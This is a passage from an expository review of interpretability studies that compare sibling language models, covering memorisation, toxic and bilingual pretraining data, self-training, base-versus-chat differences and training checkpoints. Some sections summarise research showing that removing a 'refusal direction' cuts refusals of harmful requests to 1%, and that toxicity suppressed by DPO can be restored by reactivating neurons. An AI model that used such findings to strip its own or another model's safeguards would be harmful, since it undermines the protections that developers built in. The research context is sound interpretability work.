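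Forgetting seems to matter. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter siblings that received the insertions during only part of training. The model that received all the copies in the first quarter showed no memorisation of them at the end of training, while the one that received them in the last quarter memorised more than a model that had received them throughout.

This appears to contradict Biderman and colleagues, who found that the sequences memorised by the largest Pythia models came about equally from all parts of training, and concluded that order has little effect. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model could continue its first 32 tokens with the next 32. One likely explanation for the difference is that many of the sequences Pythia memorised also occur elsewhere in the corpus, so the position of one copy matters little because the model is also trained on the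 others. Hubble's timing experiment, by contrast, moved all the copies together.

Treatments may affect each other when so many are put into one model. For example, learning one biography 256 times might change how well the model learns another. As a partial check, Wei and colleagues trained three siblings that each received only one kind of inserted text, related to copyright, privacy or test questions. Each memorised its own texts about as well as the model that received all three kinds did.

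Wei and colleagues measured the models' predictions and generated text, and left their internals to later work. Hubble therefore shows that repetition causes memorisation, but not which internal changes are responsible. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the type of intervention that could help identify them. Switching off one attention head in the first layer of a small model left only six of the tested memorised sequences recoverable. It also raised prediction error on other text by about 0.25 (28% higher perplexity), so the head isn't used only for memorised text.

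### Adding toxic text

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can backfire, because a model that has rarely encountered toxicity may not represent it separately from other things. Suppressing toxicity in such a model would then damage unrelated abilities.

They first tested the idea on a toy transformer with 12 features and a residual stream only 4 numbers wide, which forces the features to overlap. They defined the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

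Entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others. The researchers made one group of features rare in the training data and trained ten models with different random seeds at each level of rarity. When these features were more common, their entanglement was lower and closer to the average for the other features.

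Li and colleagues then trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus, mixed with text from the internet forum 4chan. They kept the C4 text at about 20 billion tokens and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two seeds for each share. Differences between the models therefore can't be due to a loss of clean text, but the models with the most 4chan text trained on 28% more text in total than those with none. No sibling received the same amount of extra clean text to control for this.

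Separate probes trained on each attention head to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones were, on average, about 0.9 points more accurate in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the clean model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The toxic-data model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate. The interval reflects only variation between heads, not between training runs.

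Li and colleagues describe this as a less entangled representation of toxicity, but they measured entanglement only in the toy model. A probe can become more accurate because the representations of toxic and harmless sentences are further apart, even if the toxicity direction overlaps with other features as much as before.

The effect on behaviour was much larger. The researchers used the probes to choose 30 heads and steered the model by shifting those heads' outputs away from toxicity as it wrote. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text, using prompts from the ToxiGen dataset. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and "loss" is prediction error on ordinary text.

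| Steering | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% toxic data: toxicity | 10% toxic data: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Steering at the same nominal strength damages the toxic-data model more, so comparing across a row is misleading. Comparing the models at similar losses is fairer, and the toxic-data model still does better. With weak steering, it is less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss is much lower. The advantage is less consistent on a second set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts. On these prompts, the toxic-data model with medium steering scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, about the same as the clean model with strong steering, which scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

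The benefit also appears with preference training, which lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score only from 41.4 to 38.9 but lowered the 10% model's score to 27.5.

This evidence does not establish that the better representation made toxicity easier to suppress, only that the two changes occurred together. Steering the chosen heads affects toxicity in both models, but that does not show that more accurate heads explain the difference between the models. The benefit from steering was greatest at 10% toxic data and then declined, while the models' ability to recognise toxic text kept improving up to 25%. The head-by-head comparison also used the 25% model, not the 10% model, which was easiest to steer.

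Another explanation is that the toxic-data model learned 4chan's style as a distinct way of writing, which is easy to switch off as a whole. To test whether probe accuracy matters, Li and colleagues could steer the 10% model using only heads whose probes are no more accurate than the clean model's best 30. If the model were still much easier to steer than the clean model, probe accuracy wouldn't be the reason.

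### Adding a second language

*Double Trouble*, which compared bilingual and English-only models, is a useful example of how to rule out other explanations for an internal difference, although it did not measure the models' behaviour.

The study has 40 models with 310 million parameters, all with the same tokenizer. It measures where English concepts lie between pairs of opposites. For example, "wedding dress" might lie closer to "white" or to "red", depending on the model. Because separately trained models have different axes, the researchers first found the rotation that best lined up 3,000 common English words. They then compared the positions of 1,000 other concepts along 50 such contrasts:

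Disagreement = average over concepts of |position in model A − position in model B|

Gap = disagreement (English-only and bilingual) − average disagreement (two English-only seeds)

Using different words for the alignment and the test matters because a rotation fitted to the test words could hide real differences between the models.

The second language takes up training steps, so no single comparison can match both the amount of English and the total training. The researchers therefore matched one at a time, and ran each comparison both with shared English documents and with separate ones. Every bilingual model trained for 3,000 steps, half of them in English.

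| What the comparison matches | English-only steps | English documents | Average disagreement between seeds | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 | Shared | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | 1,500 | Separate | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 | Shared | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training | 3,000 | Separate | 3.20 | 0.32 |

The gap is positive in every row. A lack of English can't explain the first two rows, and longer training can't explain the last two. Training on different English documents isn't the only reason the models differ. The gap also remained when a more flexible map replaced the rotation.

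But the gaps are small, at 7% to 17% of the disagreement between two English-only seeds. That disagreement has a standard deviation across seed pairs of 0.18 at 1,500 steps and 0.30 at 3,000. The typical gap is only about one to two of these standard deviations, and each bilingual condition has a single seed, so the result for any one language could be chance. The gaps go in the same direction for all eight languages, which is more persuasive, but the number of model pairs suggests that all eight comparisons use the same English-only model at each training length. If that model were unusual, all eight gaps would rise together.

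Differences in the amount of training could also explain these results, since disagreement between seeds grows from 2.26 to 3.20 as training continues. In the first two rows, the bilingual model has trained twice as long as its sibling, but the baseline comes from two models that both stopped at 1,500 steps. The study already has the checkpoints for a fairer baseline, which would pair an English-only model at 1,500 steps with one from a different seed at 3,000. The same pair would help with the last two rows, where the bilingual model has had half as much English as its sibling. If the two English-only models disagreed as much as the bilingual pairs do, the second language would not be needed to explain the results.

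If the effect is real, it isn't specific to cultural concepts. The average gap across the shared-document comparisons was 0.39 for cultural concepts such as foods, festivals and family roles, and 0.48 for a control set of physical terms such as body parts. Differences were largest in the middle layers and had appeared by the first checkpoint, at step 500. Nobody has tested whether these differences affect what the models write.

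### Training on a model's own output

Some text on the web now comes from language models, so new models may learn partly from earlier models' writing. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version of this in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They had Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B each write about 5 million tokens, then trained each model on its own output. They repeated this with the resulting models for five generations.

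Each original model had a matched control line of siblings that trained on the same amount of real text with the same settings. Pythia's perplexity on real text rose from 23.2 to about 30 even when it trained only on real text, so comparing the synthetic line's later generations with the original model would have overstated the harm from synthetic text. By the fifth generation, perplexity in the synthetic line was 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

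To track internal changes, Gupte and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders trained on the original models to each new generation, first unchanged and then after some further training on that generation's activations. The unchanged autoencoders reconstructed activations less accurately in the synthetic line than in the control, and the difference grew over the generations. In Gemma, it was small in layer 5 and large in layer 19. Further training removed most of the difference in both models, so sparse features could still describe the new activations, though the original features could not.

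In Pythia's synthetic line, information was also less concentrated in a few autoencoder features than in the control. The researchers trained probes for 35 properties, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. Probes that could use every feature did about as well in both lines, so the information was still there, but probes limited to the one, two or five most useful features did worse in the synthetic line, even after the autoencoder's further training.

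A small example shows how an autoencoder can rebuild activations just as well while its features become less useful. Suppose one feature is 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for legal text and 0 otherwise. An autoencoder could rebuild the same activations from a rotated pair:

new feature 1 = (French + legal) / √2

new feature 2 = (legal − French) / √2

A French novel and an English contract now both have a value of 0.71 on the first new feature, so that feature alone doesn't distinguish them. A probe that uses both features can still identify French perfectly.

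Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind after further training. Each line was trained with only one seed, and the reported error bars cover only the autoencoders' further training. The finding about concentrated information is therefore based on one pair of Pythia lines.

The models became worse at predicting text as their internals changed, but the study doesn't show that one caused the other. Some of its experiments switch off autoencoder features, but they measure the effect on probes rather than on the model's predictions. The design also can't separate the effects of repeated feedback from those of synthetic text in general. To do that, Gupte and colleagues would need a third line of models, with every generation trained on new text from the original model. If that line's internals changed just as much, errors accumulating across generations wouldn't be the main cause.

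### Carrying a data treatment into post-training

Later training might remove the effects that a change in pretraining data has on a base model. This can be checked with Minder's sibling models, one pretrained on text with artificial correlations and the other on text without them. The model without the correlations also has a version with supervised fine-tuning, and Minder's *nanochat-d26 chat model, RL on GSM8K (973M)* is that version after one round of reinforcement learning on school maths problems. The model with the correlations has counterparts at both stages.

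So far, the published comparison covers only the base models' general ability. On new text, the error was 0.7232 bits per byte for Minder's untreated model and 0.7253 for the treated one, a difference of 0.3%. These scores don't show whether the treated model represents the inserted correlations. A team could train the same probe on both siblings at all three stages. If the results differed between the base models but not after fine-tuning, the team would need to test whether the information was gone or only harder to read.

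## What do base models and their post-trained versions show?

Developers who release a model's weights often publish both the base model and a chat version made from it, so this is the easiest found pair to get. The two models are also matched in architecture and pretraining, so their neurons mostly correspond.

Post-training changes several things at once. It adds new text, such as conversations and worked solutions, as well as new objectives and more training. It usually also introduces a chat format, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. If a feature appears only in the chat model, any of these changes could be the reason. Many base models have also already trained on instructions, so the two models may differ less than their names would lead a reader to expect.

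### Splitting post-training into stages

Some of these changes can be separated by comparing neighbouring stages of Olmo 3, or of Tülu 3, another open project from Ai2 with a checkpoint for each stage. Supervised fine-tuning brings new text and the chat format, but the model still learns by predicting the next token. Preference training changes the objective. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other:

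Loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

P is the probability the model gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the model, made before this stage began, gives it. σ is the sigmoid function, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, compared with the frozen copy.

The order of the stages matters because the frozen copy already contains the effects of earlier stages. Reinforcement learning also depends on those stages because the model learns from its own answers, so rewarding correct proofs does little for a model that never writes one. The difference between neighbouring checkpoints is therefore the effect of a stage on a model already shaped by the earlier stages.

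Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gives a stage-by-stage comparison of recent models. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." They agreed to a remarkable degree, with "oak" making up 95% of the answers about trees. Parikh then gave the same prompts to checkpoints from three open pipelines and measured how often they gave the most common answer:

| Pipeline | Base (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After preference training (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
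|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23 | 54 | 58 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25 | 37 | 43 | 42 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 | 22 | 19 | 18 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference in every pipeline, but it also always came first. It added 31 points to OLMo 3.1 32B, and preference training then added only 4. Preference training might have added far more if it had come first.

Part of the first step is also learning to answer questions at all, which base models don't do reliably. To get around this, Parikh compared the probabilities each checkpoint gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% for guessing. For OLMo 3.1 32B, this figure was 68% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, while the most common answer's share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%. Fine-tuning apparently raised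 the probability of answers the model already ranked first.

The word "serendipity" was an exception. When Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 32B to pick any word, the base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning the model chose it 14% of the time, more often than any other word. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and an artificial random-word tool in that data also returns it most often.

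Parikh calls the stage comparisons correlational, and proposes training a base model with and without the examples that contain the word. That caution is right for the claim about the examples, but may be excessive for the stage as a whole, because Ai2 made the later checkpoint by training the earlier one. Unless the change of prompt format explains the jump from 0% to 14%, something in supervised fine-tuning very probably caused it. The comparisons also measure only outputs and probabilities, so they don't show what changed inside the model.

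### Evidence that post-training redirects what is already there

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's internal structure post-training creates. Some think it mostly changes when and how strongly a model uses mechanisms the base model already has. The best-known evidence for this view is from 2024 and comes from models that were already small or old by then.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied LLaMA-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. The models read a list of seven boxes and their contents, such as "the apple is in Box F", then had to say what one box contained. The researchers patched activations along the connections between attention heads and found 72 heads in LLaMA that together did the task. Some work out where in the list the right box appears, others pass that position along, and the last group looks up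 the object there.

The team then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model (%) | Accuracy with only the 72 heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | – | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

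Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. A search for circuits from scratch in the arithmetic models found 175 heads in each, including roughly all of the original ones. The added heads performed the same functions as the original ones. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism without fundamentally changing it.

The evidence supports this for the general method, but the post-trained models could still have a lot of new structure. The original heads account for only 7 of Goat's 16 points of improvement, and the rest depends on heads outside the original circuit. The researchers also left all the feed-forward blocks in place, so changes there wouldn't show up as a different circuit. Vicuna, the only one of the three with anything like ordinary chat training, barely improved, so there was little change to explain.

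Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They trained a probe to detect toxic text and looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in a direction similar to the probe's. Several of these promoted insults or obscenities. Subtracting one such output vector from the model's last layer lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirms that the direction affects what the model writes.

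DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, and the toxic neurons' own weights were practically the same. These neurons became less active because small changes throughout the network shifted the residual stream, which lowered their pre-activations on prompts that used to activate them. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation falls from 2 to −2, its output drops to almost zero even though its own weights haven't changed.

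Lee and colleagues describe the toxic abilities as "not removed, but rather bypassed", and they restored the toxicity by reactivating the neurons. This is good evidence that the ability survived DPO, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from deactivating those neurons, since DPO might also have reduced toxicity in other ways. A team could test this by holding the neurons at their pre-DPO activations in the post-DPO model and measuring how much of the improvement disappears.

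### Evidence for new structure

The other view is that post-training also builds things the base model lacks. Some of the best evidence for this comes from 134 features in Gemma 2 2B that Minder and colleagues labelled chat-only using a BatchTopK crosscoder.

Many of these features have clear meanings relevant to a chat assistant. One is active when a user asks for harmful instructions, and another when a user states something false. Others respond to questions about the model's feelings, or to requests for a summary or an answer of a certain length.

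The features also affect behaviour. When the researchers added the feature for harmful requests to the question "How do I make cheese?", the chat model declined to give instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety. When they instead added a feature for stereotyped questions, the model warned about harmful stereotypes. It still went on to discuss cheese in both cases.

However, about 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. These features could be new simply because the format is new. To separate the effects of format and content, a team could fine-tune a sibling on the same conversations with ordinary labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:", which a base model has seen many times. Features that appeared in both siblings would not depend on the special tokens.

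Some results from the same study fit the first view better. Minder and colleagues found 109 matching pairs of chat-only and base-only features with their L1 crosscoder. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts. Some of these pairs may each be a single concept that both models represent alike but use in different situations.

The lack of new features in the medical and reasoning models may also mean that later training creates fewer new features than the first round of chat training does. However, the BatchTopK crosscoder may have missed some new features because of its bias toward shared ones.

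### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

The answer may depend on which ability is studied. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared four abilities, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

To study factual knowledge, researchers patched activations from true statements into false ones and recorded where this changed the model's verdict. The resulting maps for the base and Instruct versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. This measure would miss small changes, because the researchers set values in the weaker half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps. But the high correlations are good evidence that the most important locations stayed the same.

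The truth direction was a model's average activation on true statements minus its average on false ones, and it can be used to probe or steer the model. On Llama Instruct, probes made from the base model did about as well as probes made from Instruct itself, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. Steering Instruct with the base model's direction also worked about as well as steering it with its own.

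Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in each model by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Here is how often Llama Instruct refused after they removed or added a direction:

| Direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it (%) | Harmless requests refused after adding it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 0 |
| From Instruct | 1 | 100 |
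| From the supervised fine-tuned model | 36 | 98 |
| From the base model | 95 | 8 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The directions they measured did change, but the base model's direction may be a poor measure of refusal. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the direction found by comparing harmful with harmless requests may have reflected differences in subject matter instead. Removing this direction from the base model lowered refusals only to 17%. But adding it to the supervised fine-tuned model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, so it does sometimes transfer.

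The supervised fine-tuned model is Tülu 3, which Ai2 trained from the same Llama base as Instruct but with different data, so it isn't an earlier stage of Instruct. Its refusal direction still worked quite well in Instruct, so the two models have partly interchangeable ways of refusing even though different developers post-trained them separately. The base model may have determined where refusal would develop, though similar training examples could have had the same effect.

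Transfer in the opposite direction, from chat model to base model, also suggests that refusal partly originates in the base model. According to Du and colleagues, Kissane and others found in 2024 that base models refuse some harmful requests, and that a refusal direction taken from a chat model also works in its base model. One explanation that fits these results is that a base model can already turn such a direction into a refusal, and post-training teaches it to produce the direction when a request is harmful.

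The fourth comparison concerned confidence. Some neurons in the last layer make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first. Du and colleagues found nearly the same neurons, with similar weights, in base and post-trained models, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. The toxicity experiment on GPT-2 is a reason to doubt this, because its neurons behaved differently even though their weights had hardly changed. Measuring how active the confidence neurons are in each model would be a better test.

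### Swapping parts between siblings

An internal difference between two siblings may not affect their behaviour, so researchers can check with a swap test. They run both models on the same prompt, copy an activation from one into the other, and see whether the behaviour changes. In mediation terms, a chat model running on the base model's activations stands in for the missing model, which would have the new design but the old structure.

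Swapping activations in both directions is more informative than swapping them in one. Suppose a base model refuses 20% of harmful requests and its chat version refuses 98%. Copying the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model lowers its refusal rate to 30%, but copying the chat model's activations into the base model raises its rate only to 35%. Most of the chat model's refusals therefore depend on what its earlier layers compute, but those computations aren't enough to produce most of the refusals in the base model, so the later layers must have changed too.

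Swapping a few heads, or a single direction, locates the change more precisely than swapping a whole layer. Copying a whole layer's activations at every position amounts to joining the earlier layers of one model to the later layers of the other, which narrows the cause only to one of those two sets of layers.

Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of selected heads from the arithmetic models into LLaMA. Copying the outputs of the heads that look up the object was enough to bring LLaMA up to the arithmetic models' accuracy. Copying those of the heads that pass along the position also helped, but less. LLaMA can therefore use the improved signal. But the heads that look up the object come last in the circuit, so their outputs also contain any improvements made earlier, and the test doesn't show that these heads themselves caused the improvement.

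Du and colleagues found that, for factual knowledge, activations copied from a base model into its post-trained version almost always had the expected effect, while copies in the other direction often failed. They infer that post-trained models keep the old representations and develop new ones that the base model can't use. The copies may instead have failed because the activations were the wrong size. In Gemma, for instance, the chat model's activations are generally larger than the base model's. Rescaling the activations before copying them would help test this.

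To test the special tokens in the chat format, Minder and colleagues ran the later layers of Gemma's chat model on the base model's activations, but kept the chat model's own activations at those tokens. The output was at least as similar to the real chat model's as when they instead added the most chat-specific half of the crosscoder features they tested. Adding those features had closed about 50% of the gap near the start of a response. Much of what the later layers need from chat training is therefore available at these few tokens.

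However, the crosscoder missed a lot. Across full responses, adding the chat model's version of every feature closed 59% of the gap, while adding only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A list of chat-only features therefore leaves out much of what post-training changed.

Researchers can also swap weights, for example by giving a base model the chat model's attention weights in one layer. This tests how a change made by training affects the model on all prompts at once. But a failed swap is hard to interpret because training adjusted the layers together, so a useful change in one layer may do nothing without the changes in the others.

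### Why narrowly trained siblings can mislead

Researchers often make their own post-trained siblings by fine-tuning a model on a single subject. This takes little compute, and they know exactly what the added training was. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025) reports that such models are much easier to tell apart from their originals than ordinary chat models are from theirs.

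They studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had trained on documents about a made-up fact. Others had trained on bad advice, on a word-guessing game, or on number sequences that gave them a preference for cats. For each one, the researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

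δ = average of (h fine-tuned − h original)

δ revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers converted δ into tokens for a model trained on false baking advice, they got words such as "Culinary". Adding a multiple of δ to the model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

To measure how informative these results were, researchers gave them to an AI agent built on GPT-5, which also sent five prompts to both models. The agent identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

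The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its error by representing baking all the time. They tested this with a swap along δ alone:

new h = P × h original + (I − P) × h fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ, so the swap replaces only that part of the fine-tuned model's activation with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also improved predictions of ordinary web text, as expected if δ is a harmful side effect. The web text result for Gemma was unclear because swapping along unrelated directions disturbed that model about as much.

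Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. Even one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents made a large difference, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the models also learned the made-up facts less well, especially Llama.

Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Its data covers many subjects, so no single one is worth representing all the time. The narrow trace also stood out from the effects of chat training. On two types of model, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original base model, a difference that includes all of chat training.

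A tool that finds the difference between narrowly trained siblings might therefore be detecting a constant signal that ordinary post-training doesn't produce. The same problem could affect some of the evidence about redirected mechanisms, because Goat and FLoat were trained only on arithmetic and the preference data for GPT-2 was all about toxicity. Broader training might not change a model in the same way.

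A team that wants to know how examples of refusal affect a chat model could run a full post-training recipe twice from the same base model, once with those examples and once with other conversations in their place. Both models would still have varied training, and their training data would differ only in those conversations. Post-training usually takes far less computing time than pretraining, so the team could repeat each version with several random seeds.

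## What can checkpoints from one training run show?

A base model and its chat version are two stages of the same model, and public checkpoints provide many more stages. Checkpoints from one run share their architecture, starting weights and data order. Each checkpoint is also trained from the one before it, so the neurons of neighbouring checkpoints mostly correspond.

As a model trains, many other things change along with its internal structure. Between steps 10,000 and 20,000, a Pythia model trains on another 21 billion tokens, its learning rate and prediction error fall, and it may improve at grammar, recall and arithmetic together. Any of these could be related to a change in its internal structure.

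Checkpoints from one run can differ in both learning rate and amount of training data, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, does more damage late in training than early on, and previous studies attributed this to the amount of training data. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) tested that explanation by training models with 70 and 160 million parameters on different amounts of text. The damage grew with the amount of text when the learning rate fell gradually over the whole run. When the rate stayed constant until a final drop, the damage grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one, so the learning-rate schedule was apparently responsible for most of the effect.

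### When a circuit appears just before a skill

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their four simple tasks included the John and Mary task that Xu also used and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, then measured how strongly its heads behaved like known types of head.

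Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models learned to choose later years immediately afterwards. "Name-mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the time the models learned the task with names. Tigges and colleagues conclude they can be "reasonably sure" these heads are responsible for the new skills, partly because the same heads contribute most to performance.

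The timing could have disproved this, since a circuit that forms after a skill can't have produced it, but it is only weak evidence for it. So much changes in a Pythia model around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, that almost any skill learned then will closely follow some new structure. Part of the match in timing may also come from the method, which counts only heads inside the circuit. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found before a model can do the task generally aren't meaningful.

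Their other main finding is that the heads performing a task can change while the model keeps doing it equally well, so comparing single heads across checkpoints can mislead. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head that helped with the years task lost its function near the end of training, just as a head six layers deeper took it over. Performance stayed steady, and in the task with names the circuit's main steps stayed equally important throughout. A team that looked only at the name mover that stopped would have wrongly concluded that the circuit had disappeared.

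Conversely, a representation can persist while its effect changes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used the task with years and replaced a model's early-layer activations at the starting year with those from a prompt with a different year. In models of three sizes, this raised the score by 0.08 to 0.32 at step 1,000 but lowered it by 0.67 to 0.74 at the end of training. A probe for the starting year might succeed at both checkpoints without revealing the reversal.

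### Readable information that steering can't use

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared what a probe can read with what affects the output. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. Xun trained probes to read a property of each task from the residual stream and measured how well the model's own output reflected the same property. Xun then steered the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations. These are some of the results for the largest model:

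| Training step | Probe score | Output score | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | At least 0.99 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | At least 0.99 | 0.51 | −2.43 |
| 8,000 | At least 0.99 | 0.56 | +2.49 |
| 64,000 | At least 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | At least 0.99 | 0.91 | −0.56 |

For the first two scores, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column compares the steering with random edits of the same size, and values between −2 and 2 count as no effect. Of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, 43 fell in that range. Four of the other five were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps.

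There is a clear gap between the probe and the output. But the paper's subtitle, in which representations become readable "before they become causal", goes further than the evidence. In this test they never reliably became causal, and steering had no clear effect at the final checkpoint of any model. The study also can't show when the information became readable, because the probes were almost perfect at the first checkpoint tested. They may have been detecting something obvious in the prompts that can be read even from an untrained model's activations. Running the probes on Pythia's step-0 checkpoints would test this.

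Xun's basic edit also had a length of 1 at every checkpoint. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, so the edit went from about 26 times that size to less than half of it. Xun tried other strengths and found no response where the basic edit had none, which makes it less likely that the edits were too weak. Scaling each edit to the activations at that checkpoint would still be fairer.

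Xun preregistered two hypotheses about how the onset of control shifts with model size and with training, but the data were inconclusive on both. A smaller repeat on two OLMo 2 models showed the same general pattern, but more weakly.

While preparing the study, Xun discovered that a widely copied version of Pythia 2.8B has checkpoints with different step numbers but identical weights. Xun cites a community report that the problem covers steps 0 to 6,300. Anyone using those files would wrongly find that nothing changes early in training. Comparing the files' hashes, short codes computed from their contents, is a quick way to catch this.

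### Do other runs develop in the same way?

Both of these Pythia studies follow one run per model size, so they can't separate normal development from an accident of the seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott tracked attention to the previous token:

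Score of a head = average over tokens i of (attention from token i to token i − 1)

The highest score in each model rose sharply at around step 1,000, regardless of seed or size. One curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. Scores in larger models began rising slightly earlier and reached higher values. The heads' locations were less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

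The timing may be less uniform than it looks, because Pythia's public checkpoints are hundreds of steps apart in that part of training. Heads that formed 200 steps apart in two seeds could first appear at the same checkpoint.

Trott argues that researchers who call two circuits "the same" need to specify in what respect, and proposes five:

| Respect | Question about two models | Result for previous-token heads |
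|---|---|---|
| Function | Do the heads do the same job? | Not tested |
| Development | Do they form at the same point in training? | Very similar |
| Position | Are they in the same layers? | Only partly |
| Relation | Do they work with the same kinds of component? | Not tested |
| Configuration | Do their weights have a similar geometry? | Not tested |

Trott measured where the heads attend but didn't switch them off, so their function is untested. The distinctions help in planning a comparison. If previous-token heads form at the same time in every seed but in different layers, a sibling whose heads form at step 8,000 is worth investigating, while one whose heads are a layer higher probably isn't. Trott also suggests using architecture, starting weights and training data to judge which other models a finding applies to. Varying only the seed, as this study does within each size, is the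 easiest test of a general claim.

Changing the architecture is harder. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained the Parc ("parallel architecture") models, which include a Pythia-style transformer and two kinds of recurrent model, Mamba and RWKV, with 130 to 169 million parameters. Each architecture has the same six seeds, and models that share a seed were trained on the same sequences at the same steps with the same tokenizer. Each run has 73 checkpoints, so a team can compare the architectures at the same seed and step.

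The researchers compared these models' word probabilities with simple statistics from the training text. They also included Pythia and a set of GPT-2 models, for a total of 1,418 model instances. All of them went through similar phases, in which their predictions first resembled how common each word is, then how often it follows the previous word, then how often it follows longer sequences. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from any two Parc models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures.

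Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may largely determine these phases. That seems plausible for the broad sequence, but the correlation is weaker evidence of similarity than it may appear, because any two models that have learned that "the" is common and "piano" is rare will agree considerably. When Fehlauer and colleagues compared full predictions, they found that Pythia seeds diverged sharply between steps 256 and 2,000. The Parc results also describe only outputs, and the models stopped training after about 2 billion tokens. The Parc models would be well suited to testing whether the same information becomes readable at the same step in a transformer and a recurrent model.

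### Comparing text before and after training on it

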